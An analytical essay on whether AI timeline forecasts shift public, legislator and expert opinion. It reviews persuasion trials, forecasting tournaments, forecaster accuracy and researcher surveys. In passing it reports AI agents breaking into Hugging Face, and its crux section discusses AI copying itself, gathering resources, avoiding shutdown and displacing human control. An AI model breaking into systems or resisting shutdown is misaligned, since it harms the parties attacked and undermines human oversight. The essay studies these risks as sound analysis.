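Menon and Zhang suggest that the 2060 date may have seemed more credible than claims of imminent disruption. UC Merced reports that the texts did not meaningfully change when people expected the job losses to happen, although readers may have expected automation somewhat sooner. If only one reader in five believed the 2026 date, and believing it raised worry by 0.3 standard deviations, the average for the whole group would rise by 0.06 standard deviations, too little for this trial to detect. The trial is therefore evidence that giving people an early date in a short text has little effect, but it is much weaker evidence about how people respond when they come to believe that date.

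It's also possible that people believed the forecast but didn't think a nearer danger called for different policies. Menon and Zhang connect their result to other research in which making a risk feel closer often fails to raise support for measures against it.

### A forecast for the reader's own occupation

Golin and Rauh (2022) describe the effects they found in *The Impact of Fear of Automation* as considerable. In March and April 2022 they surveyed 4,284 Americans aged 24 to 54 who were working or looking for work. Each person first estimated the chance that, within ten years, they would lose their job to automation or be unable to find one because of it, and the average estimate was about 35%. About half then saw a probability for their occupation next to their own estimate, while the control group saw neither.

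Golin and Rauh were mainly interested in the size of the surprise:

$$\Delta = \text{figure shown} - \text{own guess}$$

A worker who guessed 20% and then saw 35% had a surprise of 15 percentage points, which was bad news. The same 35% was good news for a worker in that occupation who had guessed 60%.

Very bad news, meaning a figure at least 50 points above the worker's guess, had clear effects. Compared with similar people in the control group, these workers wanted average income tax to be 4 percentage points higher and rated themselves 9.3 points more likely to join a union. They also favoured a universal basic income about twice as large, although Golin and Rauh's logarithmic scale gives a lot of weight to anyone who moves from wanting nothing to wanting a small payment. The news didn't change their plans to retrain or switch occupation.

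Among everyone who saw a figure, each extra 100 points of surprise raised an index of support for redistribution by 0.22 standard deviations. Few forecasts surprise people that much, and a worker with a 15-point surprise would move by about 0.03. Seeing any figure added about 0.06, whatever the size of the surprise. Because many workers got good news, the average surprise was only 2.4 points, so the average person who saw a figure ended up about 0.064 standard deviations more in favour of redistribution than the control group.

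Menon and Zhang's trial could not reliably have detected a difference of 0.064. Golin and Rauh found larger effects partly because they looked at how people's responses varied with the size of the surprise, while Menon and Zhang compared group averages. The two results may be closer than "considerable effects" and "no effect" suggest.

I would also be careful with the largest surprises.

The figures that Golin and Rauh showed participants came from a May 2020 survey in which workers had guessed their own risk. Some of the figures probably came from very few answers, because at least one participant who had guessed 0% saw a figure of 100%, which an average over many people could hardly reach. Golin and Rauh told half of the participants that the figure came from expert economists at Oxford, who had analysed that survey, and the other half that it came from people in similar jobs.

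Attributing the figure to experts didn't make it more persuasive. A 100-point surprise raised support for redistribution by 0.13 standard deviations when readers thought the figure came from experts and by 0.31 when they thought it came from people like themselves, though the difference could be due to chance. This doesn't refute Grace's argument that a respected source makes it safer to voice concern, because people answering an online survey alone don't risk embarrassment in front of others.

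Golin and Rauh's data also show why random assignment matters. Workers who were certain to lose their jobs, by their own estimate, scored 0.87 standard deviations higher on the redistribution index than similar workers who saw no risk. That is about four times the effect of a 100-point surprise. Either something other than fear explains much of the link between fear and policy views, or people only partly believed the figure they saw. In both cases, a poll showing that worried people want more government action would exaggerate how much a forecast could increase support for it by worrying more people.

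Workers who got good news, a figure at least 50 points below their guess, became less supportive of government spending on training and income support, by 0.25 standard deviations. Forecasters who want to raise concern sometimes overlook that a forecast can also reassure people. Someone who expects superintelligence next year might relax after reading a careful forecast of 2040.

Zhang had run three experiments before she worked with Menon. Berkman Klein Center's *no rage against machines* (2019) quotes her conclusion that raising awareness of automation didn't increase support for policies to prepare workers for it. According to Golin and Rauh, her participants did update their beliefs about automation. Zhang published the work in 2022 with the subtitle "Threat of Automation Does Not Change Policy Preferences". If people changed their expectations but kept their policy views, disbelief can't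 fully explain the weak results.

### A politician's statement and a real petition

The largest of these trials used a political message instead of a dated forecast. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026), a discussion paper that has not been peer reviewed, reports a survey of 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. Some read one of three versions of a statement by an invented politician, and a control group read nothing. In the pessimistic version, the politician predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions and promised to protect workers. In the optimistic version, the politician predicted new jobs and higher productivity and promised to promote AI. In the balanced version, the politician called the future uncertain and promised to do both.

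In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene on automation and AI. The pessimistic statement raised this by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. The pessimistic statement raised it by 10.8 points in Italy and 6.3 in the United States, but by 2.7 in Germany, an effect too small to distinguish from zero.

These effects are larger than any of Menon and Zhang's policy results, but people had only to say whether politicians should intervene, which is easier to agree to than a particular tax or rule. The pessimistic statement also included a promise to act, so some readers may have responded to the promise more than to the prediction. When Battiston and colleagues asked about particular policies, all three statements, including the optimistic one, slightly raised support for redistribution. Reading about AI may make people more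 likely to select policies from a list, whatever the text predicts.

Participants could also offer to sign one of three petitions on Change.org, which is closer to action than stating an opinion is. The pessimistic statement increased the number of people who wanted politicians to do something, but it had no significant effect on willingness to sign. The optimistic and balanced statements reduced willingness to sign by about 3 percentage points.

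Almost 43% of the sample said they would sign a petition about AI, but only about 3% did. Part of the drop is due to the set-up, because the link came on the last screen and took people away from the survey. But a legislator who learns that 43% of voters say they would sign such a petition should still expect far fewer signatures. Battiston and colleagues couldn't trace the signatures to the statements people had read, so we can't tell from the trial whether any statement changed the number of real signatures.

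| Trial | What people read | What changed | What didn't change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menon and Zhang | Experts expect AI to replace workers by 2026, 2030 or 2060 | Worry, with the three dates pooled | Support for policies |
| Golin and Rauh | The chance of job loss in the reader's occupation | Support for redistribution, plans to join a union | Plans to retrain or change occupation |
| Battiston and colleagues | A politician's pessimistic statement about jobs | The wish for politicians to intervene | Willingness to sign a petition |

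The personal relevance of the message may explain some of the differences. Golin and Rauh gave each worker a number about her own occupation, which is harder to dismiss as irrelevant to her than a prediction about the whole economy. Battiston and colleagues describe an unpublished experiment by Massimo Anelli and co-authors that went further by showing workers videos of language models performing their occupation's most frequent core task. The videos affected support for an automation tax and for AI regulation, but not for ordinary redistribution.

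Those videos were demonstrations, so they changed people's views on regulation without any forecast. This does not show that demonstrations work better than forecasts, because Anelli and his co-authors used different people, questions and policies from Menon and Zhang. We cannot tell how much of the difference in results is due to the videos. A fairer test would randomly give workers in the same occupation either a video of what AI can do now or a forecast of what it will do in 2030.

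### Minutes of reading and years of exposure

Battiston and colleagues resurveyed 2,991 of their participants about two months later and found no remaining differences in policy views between the groups. With roughly 750 people in each group, the follow-up could easily have missed a lasting difference of 3 percentage points in the wish for intervention, but probably not one of 6.7 points. Much had also happened in those two months, including Donald Trump's election and the collapse of the German government.

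Experiments in which people read one text for a few minutes could understate the effect of forecasts. A message whose effect fades in two months may still matter if people keep hearing it. Researchers and legislators who follow AI have seen forecasts over many years, often from people they know, and have had time to check some of them. Even the adversarial collaboration, in which forecasters who disagreed about AI risk debated it for weeks, was brief compared with that.

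Battiston and colleagues' trial could also overstate the effect a statement would have on a busy legislator, who can stop reading after the first line. Participants had to pay attention because they couldn't continue until they had correctly answered questions about the statement. When the researchers looked only at people who had made fewer than three mistakes, the effects roughly doubled.

Menon and Zhang, and Battiston and colleagues, collected their answers in 2024, before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. A reader who found a forecast for 2030 far-fetched then might find it plausible now. Only repeating the trial would show whether the weak response to dates is lasting or reflects what AI looked like in 2024.

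### Emails to legislators

Legislators may respond differently from the public because they can do more about a problem and have staff to look into it. Surveys such as *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) record what officials think, but showing what changes their behaviour requires an experiment.

Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff emailed more than 7,300 US state legislative offices about AI policy in late 2021, about a year before the release of ChatGPT. They randomly varied whether the email used expert information, a narrative or neither. Compared with the control email, expert information raised engagement by 28% and narratives by 34%.

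Both percentages are relative to the control group. If 10 in every 100 offices had engaged with the control email, 12.8 would have engaged with the expert information and 13.4 with the narrative. At those rates, with a few thousand offices in each group, the difference between 12.8 and 13.4 could easily be chance. The trial therefore gives little reason to prefer one approach over the other, but it suggests that either can get more legislative offices to look at material about AI.

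Engagement shows only that the message reached an office, not how the legislator will vote, and the person who clicked may be an aide who never mentions it to the legislator. The expert information was also not a timeline, so the result could support the claim that legislators are open to experts on AI, but not that they respond to a forecast date.

Trials on climate change are a reason for caution about even this result. In four email trials with US policymakers, the plain control message did best. Climate change was a familiar and partisan subject, whereas AI policy was new to many state legislators in 2021, so an extra fact or story about AI may have been more welcome. That explanation is a guess, but if the AI emails worked because the subject was new, they may work less well now that legislators hear about AI all the time.

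### The Harvard audience

In a survey at a Harvard event in 2026, the audience's median estimate of the risk from AI rose from 50% to 70% after a talk and a debate. None of the randomised trials produced a shift close to 20 percentage points.

But the event had no control group, and the audience had chosen to spend an evening hearing about AI risk. People who have just listened to a speaker may also give the answer they think the speaker wants. A median can also jump when hardly anyone changes their mind. If five people put the risk at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, and the two least worried leave before the second survey, the median rises from 50% to 70% without anyone changing their answer.

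It's still quite possible that the talk and debate persuaded people. An hour or two of argument, with a chance to hear objections, is a stronger treatment than a paragraph in an online survey. The organisers of a similar event could test this fairly easily by asking a random half of the audience for their estimates on the way in and the other half on the way out. Each person would answer only once, so nobody would feel pressure to show that they had learned something. The organisers would need to ask the second half before anyone left early.

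### Testing timelines on legislators

No published trial appears to have randomly given legislators an AI timeline and then measured what they did. Schiff and Schiff's trial reached enough state offices to show that such a study is feasible. Suppose that half of 7,300 offices received a briefing on AI risk with a capability forecast, and the other half received the same briefing without one. If 10% of the legislators who didn't receive the forecast later supported an AI safety bill, the trial would have about a four-in-five chance of detecting a rise to 12% among those who did. In the US Congress, which has 535 voting members, support would have to rise to about 18% for the same chance of detection.

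Legislators also talk to each other. If one who has read the forecast repeats it to a colleague in the control group, the measured difference between the groups shrinks even though the forecast is having an effect. Researchers could avoid this by giving the forecast to everyone in some legislatures and nobody in others, but there are only fifty states, so they would miss all but large effects.

An average over all legislators could also miss the most important effect. If a forecast persuades only the chair of one technology committee, the average will barely change, but the chair may give a hearing to a bill that would otherwise have died.

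## Forecasting tournaments, structured debate and the forecasters' track record

People in the randomised trials read a short text once and had no one to debate it with, whereas participants in some forecasting tournaments spend months on the same questions and exchange reasons with those who disagree.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It recruited 169 superforecasters and subject experts and rewarded them for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025) that neither group had materially changed the other's mind after four months of discussion.

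Karger and colleagues suspect that people look harder for evidence that confirms their views when nobody will soon prove them wrong. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and they overestimated how worried other people were.

The blogger Scott Alexander suggested a simpler explanation, that many participants had hardly encountered the arguments about AI before and that a couple of months, shared with a dozen other questions, was too little time to absorb them. The institute tested this with a smaller, much more intensive debate.

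### Eight weeks of argument

The follow-up was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics and 11 people who were concerned about AI, who worked on the project through April and May 2023. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. The journal *Risk Analysis* published the work in 2025 as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

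Every participant estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. A catastrophe meant extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below a million or annual world GDP below \$1tn for at least a million years. The sceptics read Karnofsky's *Most Important Century* essays, and most of them questioned AI risk experts in three one-hour sessions. Every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other side and had to summarise that person's view.

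| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median hours of work | 80 | 31 |
| Median estimate at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median estimate at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Mean at the start | 0.54% | 28.4% |
| Mean at the end | 0.46% | 23.8% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

The sceptics' median rose slightly while their mean fell, so there was no clear movement in either direction. The concerned group became less worried. Six lowered their estimates and nobody raised one, but only some of this had to do with the sceptics. Three of the six said they lowered their numbers because politicians and the public were starting to pay attention after the recent release of GPT-4. One went from 60% to 30%, partly because slowing AI research now seemed more feasible.

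These three people thought the danger had shrunk because others had begun to take it seriously, so a falling risk forecast is not necessarily a sign of complacency.

Misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the remaining gap, because by the end each side could list the other's best arguments in roughly the other side's words. The sceptics stressed that many things would have to go wrong in a short time and that killing everyone is hard. The concerned group stressed that progress was fast, that nobody knew how to make very capable systems reliably do what people intend, and that competition would make companies careless.

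The sceptics also took small risks seriously. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Another thought governments should respond in the same way to a 1% chance that AI kills 60% of humanity as to a 25% chance, because both were far above that person's threshold for action.

### Agreement about capability, disagreement about risk

The two groups held similar views on several of the most disputed capabilities. Both expected "powerful AI" by 2100, which the organisers defined as AI that outperforms humans in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work. The median sceptic put the probability at 90% and the median concerned participant put it at 88%. If an AI catastrophe requires powerful AI, then $P(H \mid C)$ is about $0.12/90$, or 0.13%, for the sceptics and $20/88$, or 23%, for the concerned. Dividing one median by another gives only a rough estimate, but no plausible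 correction would remove a difference of more than a hundredfold.

The questions about 2030 show the same thing in more detail. For each question, participants estimated how likely the answer was to be yes, and how likely a catastrophe would be if it was. The researchers calculated the likelihood of catastrophe if the answer was no.

| Question (by 2030 unless stated) | Chance of yes: concerned, sceptics | Concerned group's risk estimate: if yes, if no | Sceptics' risk estimate: if yes, if no |
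|---|---|---|---|
| AI coding milestone | 65%, 70% | 25%, 16% | 0.12%, 0.12% |
| AI solves novel maths problems | 10%, 20% | 20%, 24% | 0.12%, 0.10% |
| AI writes and deploys new AI | 10%, 2% | 30%, 21% | 0.21%, 0.10% |
| METR finds that AI can replicate, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 25%, 1% | 25%, 23% | 1.0%, 0.10% |
| World economy grows over 15% in a year (by 2070) | 43%, 2% | 26%, 20% | 0.50%, 0.10% |

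The sceptics thought the coding and maths milestones were slightly more likely than the concerned group did, but said that reaching the coding milestone would not change their estimate of the risk of catastrophe. Someone who shows them a chart of improving software skills is therefore telling them something they already believed and considered irrelevant to that risk.

Concerned participants and sceptics did disagree about capabilities that are harder to measure. The median forecast for when AI would displace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the world was 2045 among concerned participants and 2450 among sceptics. Sceptics expected that many important tasks would still need people, that robotics would progress slowly, and that companies or governments would choose not to deploy some powerful systems. METR's time horizon doesn't measure these things, so a longer time horizon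 wouldn't settle this part of the disagreement.

People who agree that a dramatic forecast has come true might still disagree about what it means for the risk of catastrophe. Ten of the 22 thought that economic growth above 15% in a year would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make it less likely, and four thought it would make no difference. Some reasoned that such growth would require dangerously powerful AI, and others that people could only get that much useful work out of AI they had learned to control.

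### Working through the strongest crux

A crux is a question whose answer would change someone's estimate. The participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes, made quick forecasts on 33 of them, and spent about an hour each on four. The question expected to reduce disagreement most was whether, by the end of 2030, METR or a similar group would conclude that leading AI models could devise ways to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off outside the laboratory. An incident such as the break-in at Hugging Face wouldn't be enough to answer it, because an AI system can break into a company without being able to do all three.

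For any such question $C$ and a catastrophe $U$, a consistent forecaster's present estimate is an average of her two possible future ones:

$$P(U) = P(C)\,P(U \mid C) + (1 - P(C))\,P(U \mid \neg C)$$

Rosenberg and colleagues worked through the numbers for one typical pair, to whom they gave the names Blake and Yael.

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
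| Estimate of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Chance of a yes | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Estimate after a yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Estimate after a no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Combining their two forecasts gives about a 22% chance of a yes. The expected gap is then $0.22 \times 30.3 + 0.78 \times 19.2$, or roughly 21.6 points, about one point less than today's. Rosenberg and colleagues give 21.48 points, a reduction of 5.35%. Their figure differs slightly, probably because they measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale.

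If METR announced that AI could copy itself and evade shutdown, Yael would become much more worried and Blake would barely react. Such evidence of dangerous capabilities would push this pair further apart, although some people hope it will bring the two camps together. The question reduces their expected disagreement only because a no is more likely, and a no would reassure Yael.

Blake reacts less than most sceptics. The median sceptic would go from 0.1% to 1% after a yes, but gave a yes only a 1% chance. The sceptics generally distrusted long theoretical arguments and said that real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would change their minds. They would take two events in which AI killed large and increasing numbers of people about as seriously as METR's finding, which would still leave them a long way from 20%.

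Arithmetic partly explains why the sceptics' forecasts were expected to move so little. Someone whose forecast is 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later raising it to 1%, since $0.1 \times 1\%$ already accounts for the whole 0.1%. This evidence alone doesn't show that the sceptics are stubborn.

The researchers therefore also measured how much of each person's own uncertainty a question would remove. The measure uses entropy, which is highest when a probability is 50% and zero when the answer is certain:

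$$H(p) = -p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p)$$

$$\text{share removed} = 1 - \frac{P(C)\,H(P(U \mid C)) + (1-P(C))\,H(P(U \mid \neg C))}{H(P(U))}$$

Suppose Alice puts the probability of catastrophe at 20%, and thinks there is a 35% chance of an event that would raise her estimate to 28%. If the event doesn't happen, her estimate falls to 15.7%. Learning whether it happens would remove about 2% of her uncertainty, roughly as much as the best questions did for the typical concerned participant. When the researchers picked the best question for each person separately, the median reduction in uncertainty was 5.3% in the concerned group and 9.5% among the sceptics.

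Some questions that feature heavily in public debate had no informational value for the median participant on either side. They included whether the US economy would grow by more than 4% a year, whether AI would write published review articles and top-ten apps by itself, and whether the US government would require testing before release. Participants spent only ten minutes on each of these questions and sometimes objected to the wording, so better-worded versions might have been more informative. The researchers also didn't ask how people would respond if several surprising things happened together, which is closer to how people get evidence in practice.

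### Trusting one's own side

For each group, the most informative question about 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If three of five named safety researchers halved their estimates, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall to 6%. Seven of the nine sceptics who considered that question said their own estimates wouldn't change. The sceptics would respond instead to other superforecasters changing their minds.

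This could be deference to friends, or a reasonable inference that trusted colleagues must have learned something important. Rosenberg and colleagues lean towards the second explanation but couldn't separate the two. Either way, a forecast may influence people mainly by first convincing someone they already trust. This fits Grace's account of how concern spreads better than it fits the idea that forecasts affect everyone equally.

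Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary disagreed about which side the result reflected badly on. One argued that if a complicated argument fails to persuade intelligent people with good forecasting records, it's probably a bad argument. Another thought that the concerned side had to rely on theory because it was predicting a break with history, while a sceptic could just point out that nothing like it had happened before. The first reader has a point only if skill at forecasting events a year or two away carries over to 2100, and most of the evidence about superforecasters comes from questions that close within two years.

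### What 22 people can show

The study is good evidence that informed people can understand each other, agree about many near-term capabilities and still disagree enormously about risk. Even one such group shows that these disagreements don't always come from ignorance.

We can't estimate from this study how many people would be persuaded. None of the 11 sceptics ended with an estimate above 2%, but even if one in five similar people could be persuaded to adopt a much higher one, a sample of 11 would have about a 9% chance of including none of them. The researchers also chose participants because they disagreed strongly, and drew the sceptics from people who had taken part in the 2022 tournament without becoming worried. A legislator who has never thought about AI might be far easier to persuade.

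The study had no control group, and the news changed while it was running. A few of the detailed results also look fragile. In a ten-minute forecast, the median concerned participant said a series of worsening AI disasters would raise their estimate to 37%. When the group spent about an hour on a version of the same question, the figure was 17%, which was lower than their estimate if the disasters didn't happen.

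Adversarial collaborations can fail to converge in other fields too. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a study of scholars who had taken part in them, about 34% reported some change in beliefs, 24% reported none, and 41% said it was complicated.

### How accurate have the forecasters been?

A good forecasting record might settle the matter if argument doesn't. Ezra Karger, one of the tournament's organisers, told 80,000 Hours that people debating AI policy already rely on unstated forecasts (*Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*). Writing those forecasts down as numbers at least lets others check them later.

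By mid-2025, 38 of the 2022 tournament's questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters did about equally well overall. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups expected slower AI progress than occurred, and that superforecasters did worse than experts on AI.

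| Test | Probability experts gave to the actual result | Probability superforecasters gave |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition maths) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |

Multiplying the probabilities in each column gives this set of results a probability about 17 times as high under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. That overstates the experts' advantage, because language models improved on all three tests for much the same reasons. The superforecasters also expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, while the experts expected it in 2030. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

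Events up to 2025 don't show that the experts are right about extinction. The most worried participants hadn't made unusual forecasts about the near future, so those events couldn't test what was distinctive about their views.

The 421 people who made forecasts for 2025 in a survey by the AI Digest did better, according to a review by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. They were mostly early in their careers and unusually worried about AI. Half of them expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch wrote the review with the survey's organisers and the AI Futures Project, so it wasn't independent, but most of the results are easy to check.

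| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; 1 is the human experts' score) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard maths) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
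| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | \$4.7bn | \$16bn | \$30.4bn |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

Forecasters clearly overestimated capability only on SWE-bench Verified, and flawed tests may be part of the reason. In February 2026 OpenAI reported that at least 59% of 138 problems that models often failed had tests that rejected correct answers. Those problems make up about 82 of the benchmark's 500, so an otherwise perfect model would score only about 84%.

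The last row of the table is the most relevant to whether capability makes people worry. These forecasters expected public concern to rise about fivefold as AI improved. AI improved about as much as they had predicted or more, but concern rose by only about half. Poll respondents could name only the single most important problem, so someone could be quite worried about AI and still name inflation. Even so, the forecasters predicted public concern poorly, though they had predicted benchmarks well.

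Forecasters who expected human-level machines by 2030 and those who expected them later predicted benchmark results about equally well, so their accuracy didn't show whose longer-term forecasts to trust.

Larger expert panels have tended to underestimate AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of experts, and *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that most of the panel's forecasts fall far short of AI company leaders' warnings of imminent superintelligence. In the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted that the best model would solve 14% of a set of very hard programming problems in 2026. The institute concluded from results released soon after the survey closed that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

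In a later round, participants forecast how long METR's 80% time horizon would be by the end of 2026. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. By Naam's reading, Claude Mythos Preview has already reached about four hours.

Readers can also mistake what a panel has forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute had reported a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. The experts had predicted that 23% of the panel would later say a rapid scenario best matched events, which is different from giving that scenario a 23% chance of happening. The institute corrected the wording after critics objected, according to a comment on its *Introducing LEAP* (2025).

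### Crying wolf

One objection to forecasting an early date for AI's arrival is that if the date passes without incident, people may ignore the forecasters when the danger is real.

The AI Futures Project has graded its own scenario, *AI 2027*, which was published in April 2025. It found that events were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later revised this to "more like 75%". If the pace stayed constant, something the scenario placed at the end of 2027 would happen around the middle of 2029 at the first rate and the end of 2028 at the second. Over the same period, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus moved their date for "weakly general AI" later. *AI 2027* therefore overestimated the pace of progress, which the experts on the institute's panel had underestimated.

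Critics soon cited the apparent slowdown as evidence against the forecasts. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and many users found it disappointing. Two days later David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, wrote on X that the "Doomer narratives" had been wrong. He said that, according to those narratives, one company's model would rapidly improve itself and leave the others behind, whereas the leading models were close in capability.

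Sacks had a reasonable point about that story, which becomes less likely if the companies stay level. But a few months of ordinary progress are weak evidence about whether very capable AI would be safe. Progress also wasn't slow by METR's measure. GPT-5's time horizon was more than double that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released less than six months earlier.

The forecasters' main reply is that they never presented 2027 as a certain date. Daniel Kokotajlo, AI 2027's lead author, has said his median estimate was 2028 when the scenario came out. He moved it to around 2030 in late 2025, but a year later Mother Jones reported that he expected an intelligence explosion in 2027. These revisions are defensible as responses to new evidence, but they might also lead a busy legislator to stop listening.

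How much trust a missed date should cost depends on what the forecaster claimed. Suppose a legislator thinks it's equally likely that a forecaster does or doesn't understand AI. The forecaster gives a 30% chance of some breakthrough by 2027, while the legislator would otherwise have said 2%. If nothing happens, her confidence in him should fall from 50% to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.70}{0.5 \times 0.70 + 0.5 \times 0.98} \approx 42\%$$

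If she had understood him to be 95% sure, it should fall to about 5%. A title with a year in it encourages readers to assume that level of confidence, however carefully the authors explain their uncertainty in the text. Misses on more modest claims also add up, and three separate misses at 30% would bring her down to about 27%.

The other reply is that a warning can be worth acting on even if it usually turns out to be false. If a disaster has a 10% chance of happening each year, someone who warns of it every year will look wrong in about nine years out of ten. Similarly, people don't regret buying fire insurance in a year when their house doesn't burn down. But this defence works only if the forecaster states the 10% in advance. Otherwise, nobody can tell a sensible warning from a baseless one.

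Some of the trouble comes from using one number for two kinds of uncertainty. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a die with a star on one side, two blank sides and three sides that nobody has looked at. The chance of rolling a star is at least one in six and could be as high as four in six. CSET suggests reporting both figures, which it calls belief and plausibility respectively. A forecaster who did that would have less to retract when a date passed, but the legislator would have less to go on if her threshold for acting fell between the two figures.

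## How AI researchers came to worry

The forecasters in those debates barely changed their minds about AI risk, but some of the best-known AI researchers have changed theirs. Surveys show how opinion has changed across the field, and these researchers have given their reasons.

AI Impacts, the group behind Grace's survey of 352 researchers, has run its survey four times. It asks people who publish at leading machine-learning conferences when there will be a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence. Its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* defines this as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* kept the questions almost unchanged. Researchers answered the latest round in December 2024, but AI Impacts didn't publish it until September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an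 article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, compares the results with earlier rounds.

| Survey | Responses | Response rate | Date for a 50% chance | Median chance of an extremely bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2059 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 5% |
| December 2024 | 2,052, of which 1,580 analysed | 10% | 2042 | 10% |

The 2016 figure in the last column is the chance that such machines would have an extremely bad long-run effect, such as extinction. The two latest figures are the chance that AI causes extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power.

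Researchers' worry about AI has not grown in proportion to how much their timelines have shortened. Between 2022 and 2023, they brought their forecast date forward by 12 years, but their median risk estimate stayed at 5%. They then brought the date forward by only five more years, and the median doubled to 10%.

Even the doubling of the median overstates how much views changed. People tend to answer such questions with round numbers, so if the number saying 10% or more rises from 49 to 51 out of 100, and the rest say 5% or less, the median goes from 5% to 10%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the paper on the 2023 survey, reports that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance, depending on the wording. In the latest round, 51% did. The average estimate rose only from about 16% to 18%.

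The surveys show a large change in timelines and, at most, a modest rise in concern. Even a closer match wouldn't show that one caused the other. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, between the second and third surveys, and someone who tried it could have concluded both that progress was fast and that these systems were hard to control. Each survey also reached different people, and from 2023 AI Impacts invited authors from six publication venues instead of two.

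Concern was also fairly common before the forecast dates moved. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) reports a similar survey of experts, conducted in 2012 and 2013. The median respondent expected a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by about 2040 to 2050, and respondents put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at about one in three. "Bad" covers much more than extinction, so that figure can't go in the table. But the survey shows that ten years before ChatGPT, a group of experts could already forecast a date like today's and be quite worried.

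AI Impacts may already have the data for a better test. As in Grace's survey, some respondents are asked when AI will be able to do every task and others when it will be able to do every occupation. In the latest round, the date for occupations was still 56 years later. The questions are assigned at random, so AI Impacts could compare the two groups' estimates of risk. If the occupation group, having just given later dates, also gave lower estimates of risk, thinking about the date would probably be affecting their worry. A null result would be weaker evidence, because people can write down a date without much believing it.

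The low response rate affects estimates of the level of concern more than estimates of the trend. For example, if 51% of respondents see at least a 10% risk but only 30% of non-respondents would agree, the share among all the researchers invited is about 32%. AI Impacts found in 2023 that most groups of researchers had responded at similar rates, but it couldn't check how worried the non-respondents were. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that these surveys may attract people who are optimistic about what AI can achieve. AI Impacts also thinks its surveys reach too few people at the leading companies, who now publish less.

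### Accepting fast progress and rejecting the danger

A researcher can expect AGI soon and still think the risk argument is wrong. *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, from the Romanian technology site Playtech, reports a survey of 103 AI researchers by the publication Cybernews in October 2026. About 66% thought AGI already existed or would arrive within five years. 30% found it very plausible that AI that improves itself could be a major risk to humanity within five years, 33% found it somewhat plausible, and about 36% didn't call it plausible.

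Those totals don't show how the answers overlap, but they imply that between 2% and 36% of the researchers expected AGI within five years without finding the danger plausible. Cybernews could easily narrow that range by cross-tabulating the two questions, though the sample is so small that even the totals are rough.

Researchers can be optimistic about AI without rejecting the argument for worrying about it. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 68% of researchers thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48%, or about a third of all respondents, still gave at least a 5% chance of something as bad as extinction. The other optimists, also about a third of respondents, put the chance below 5%.

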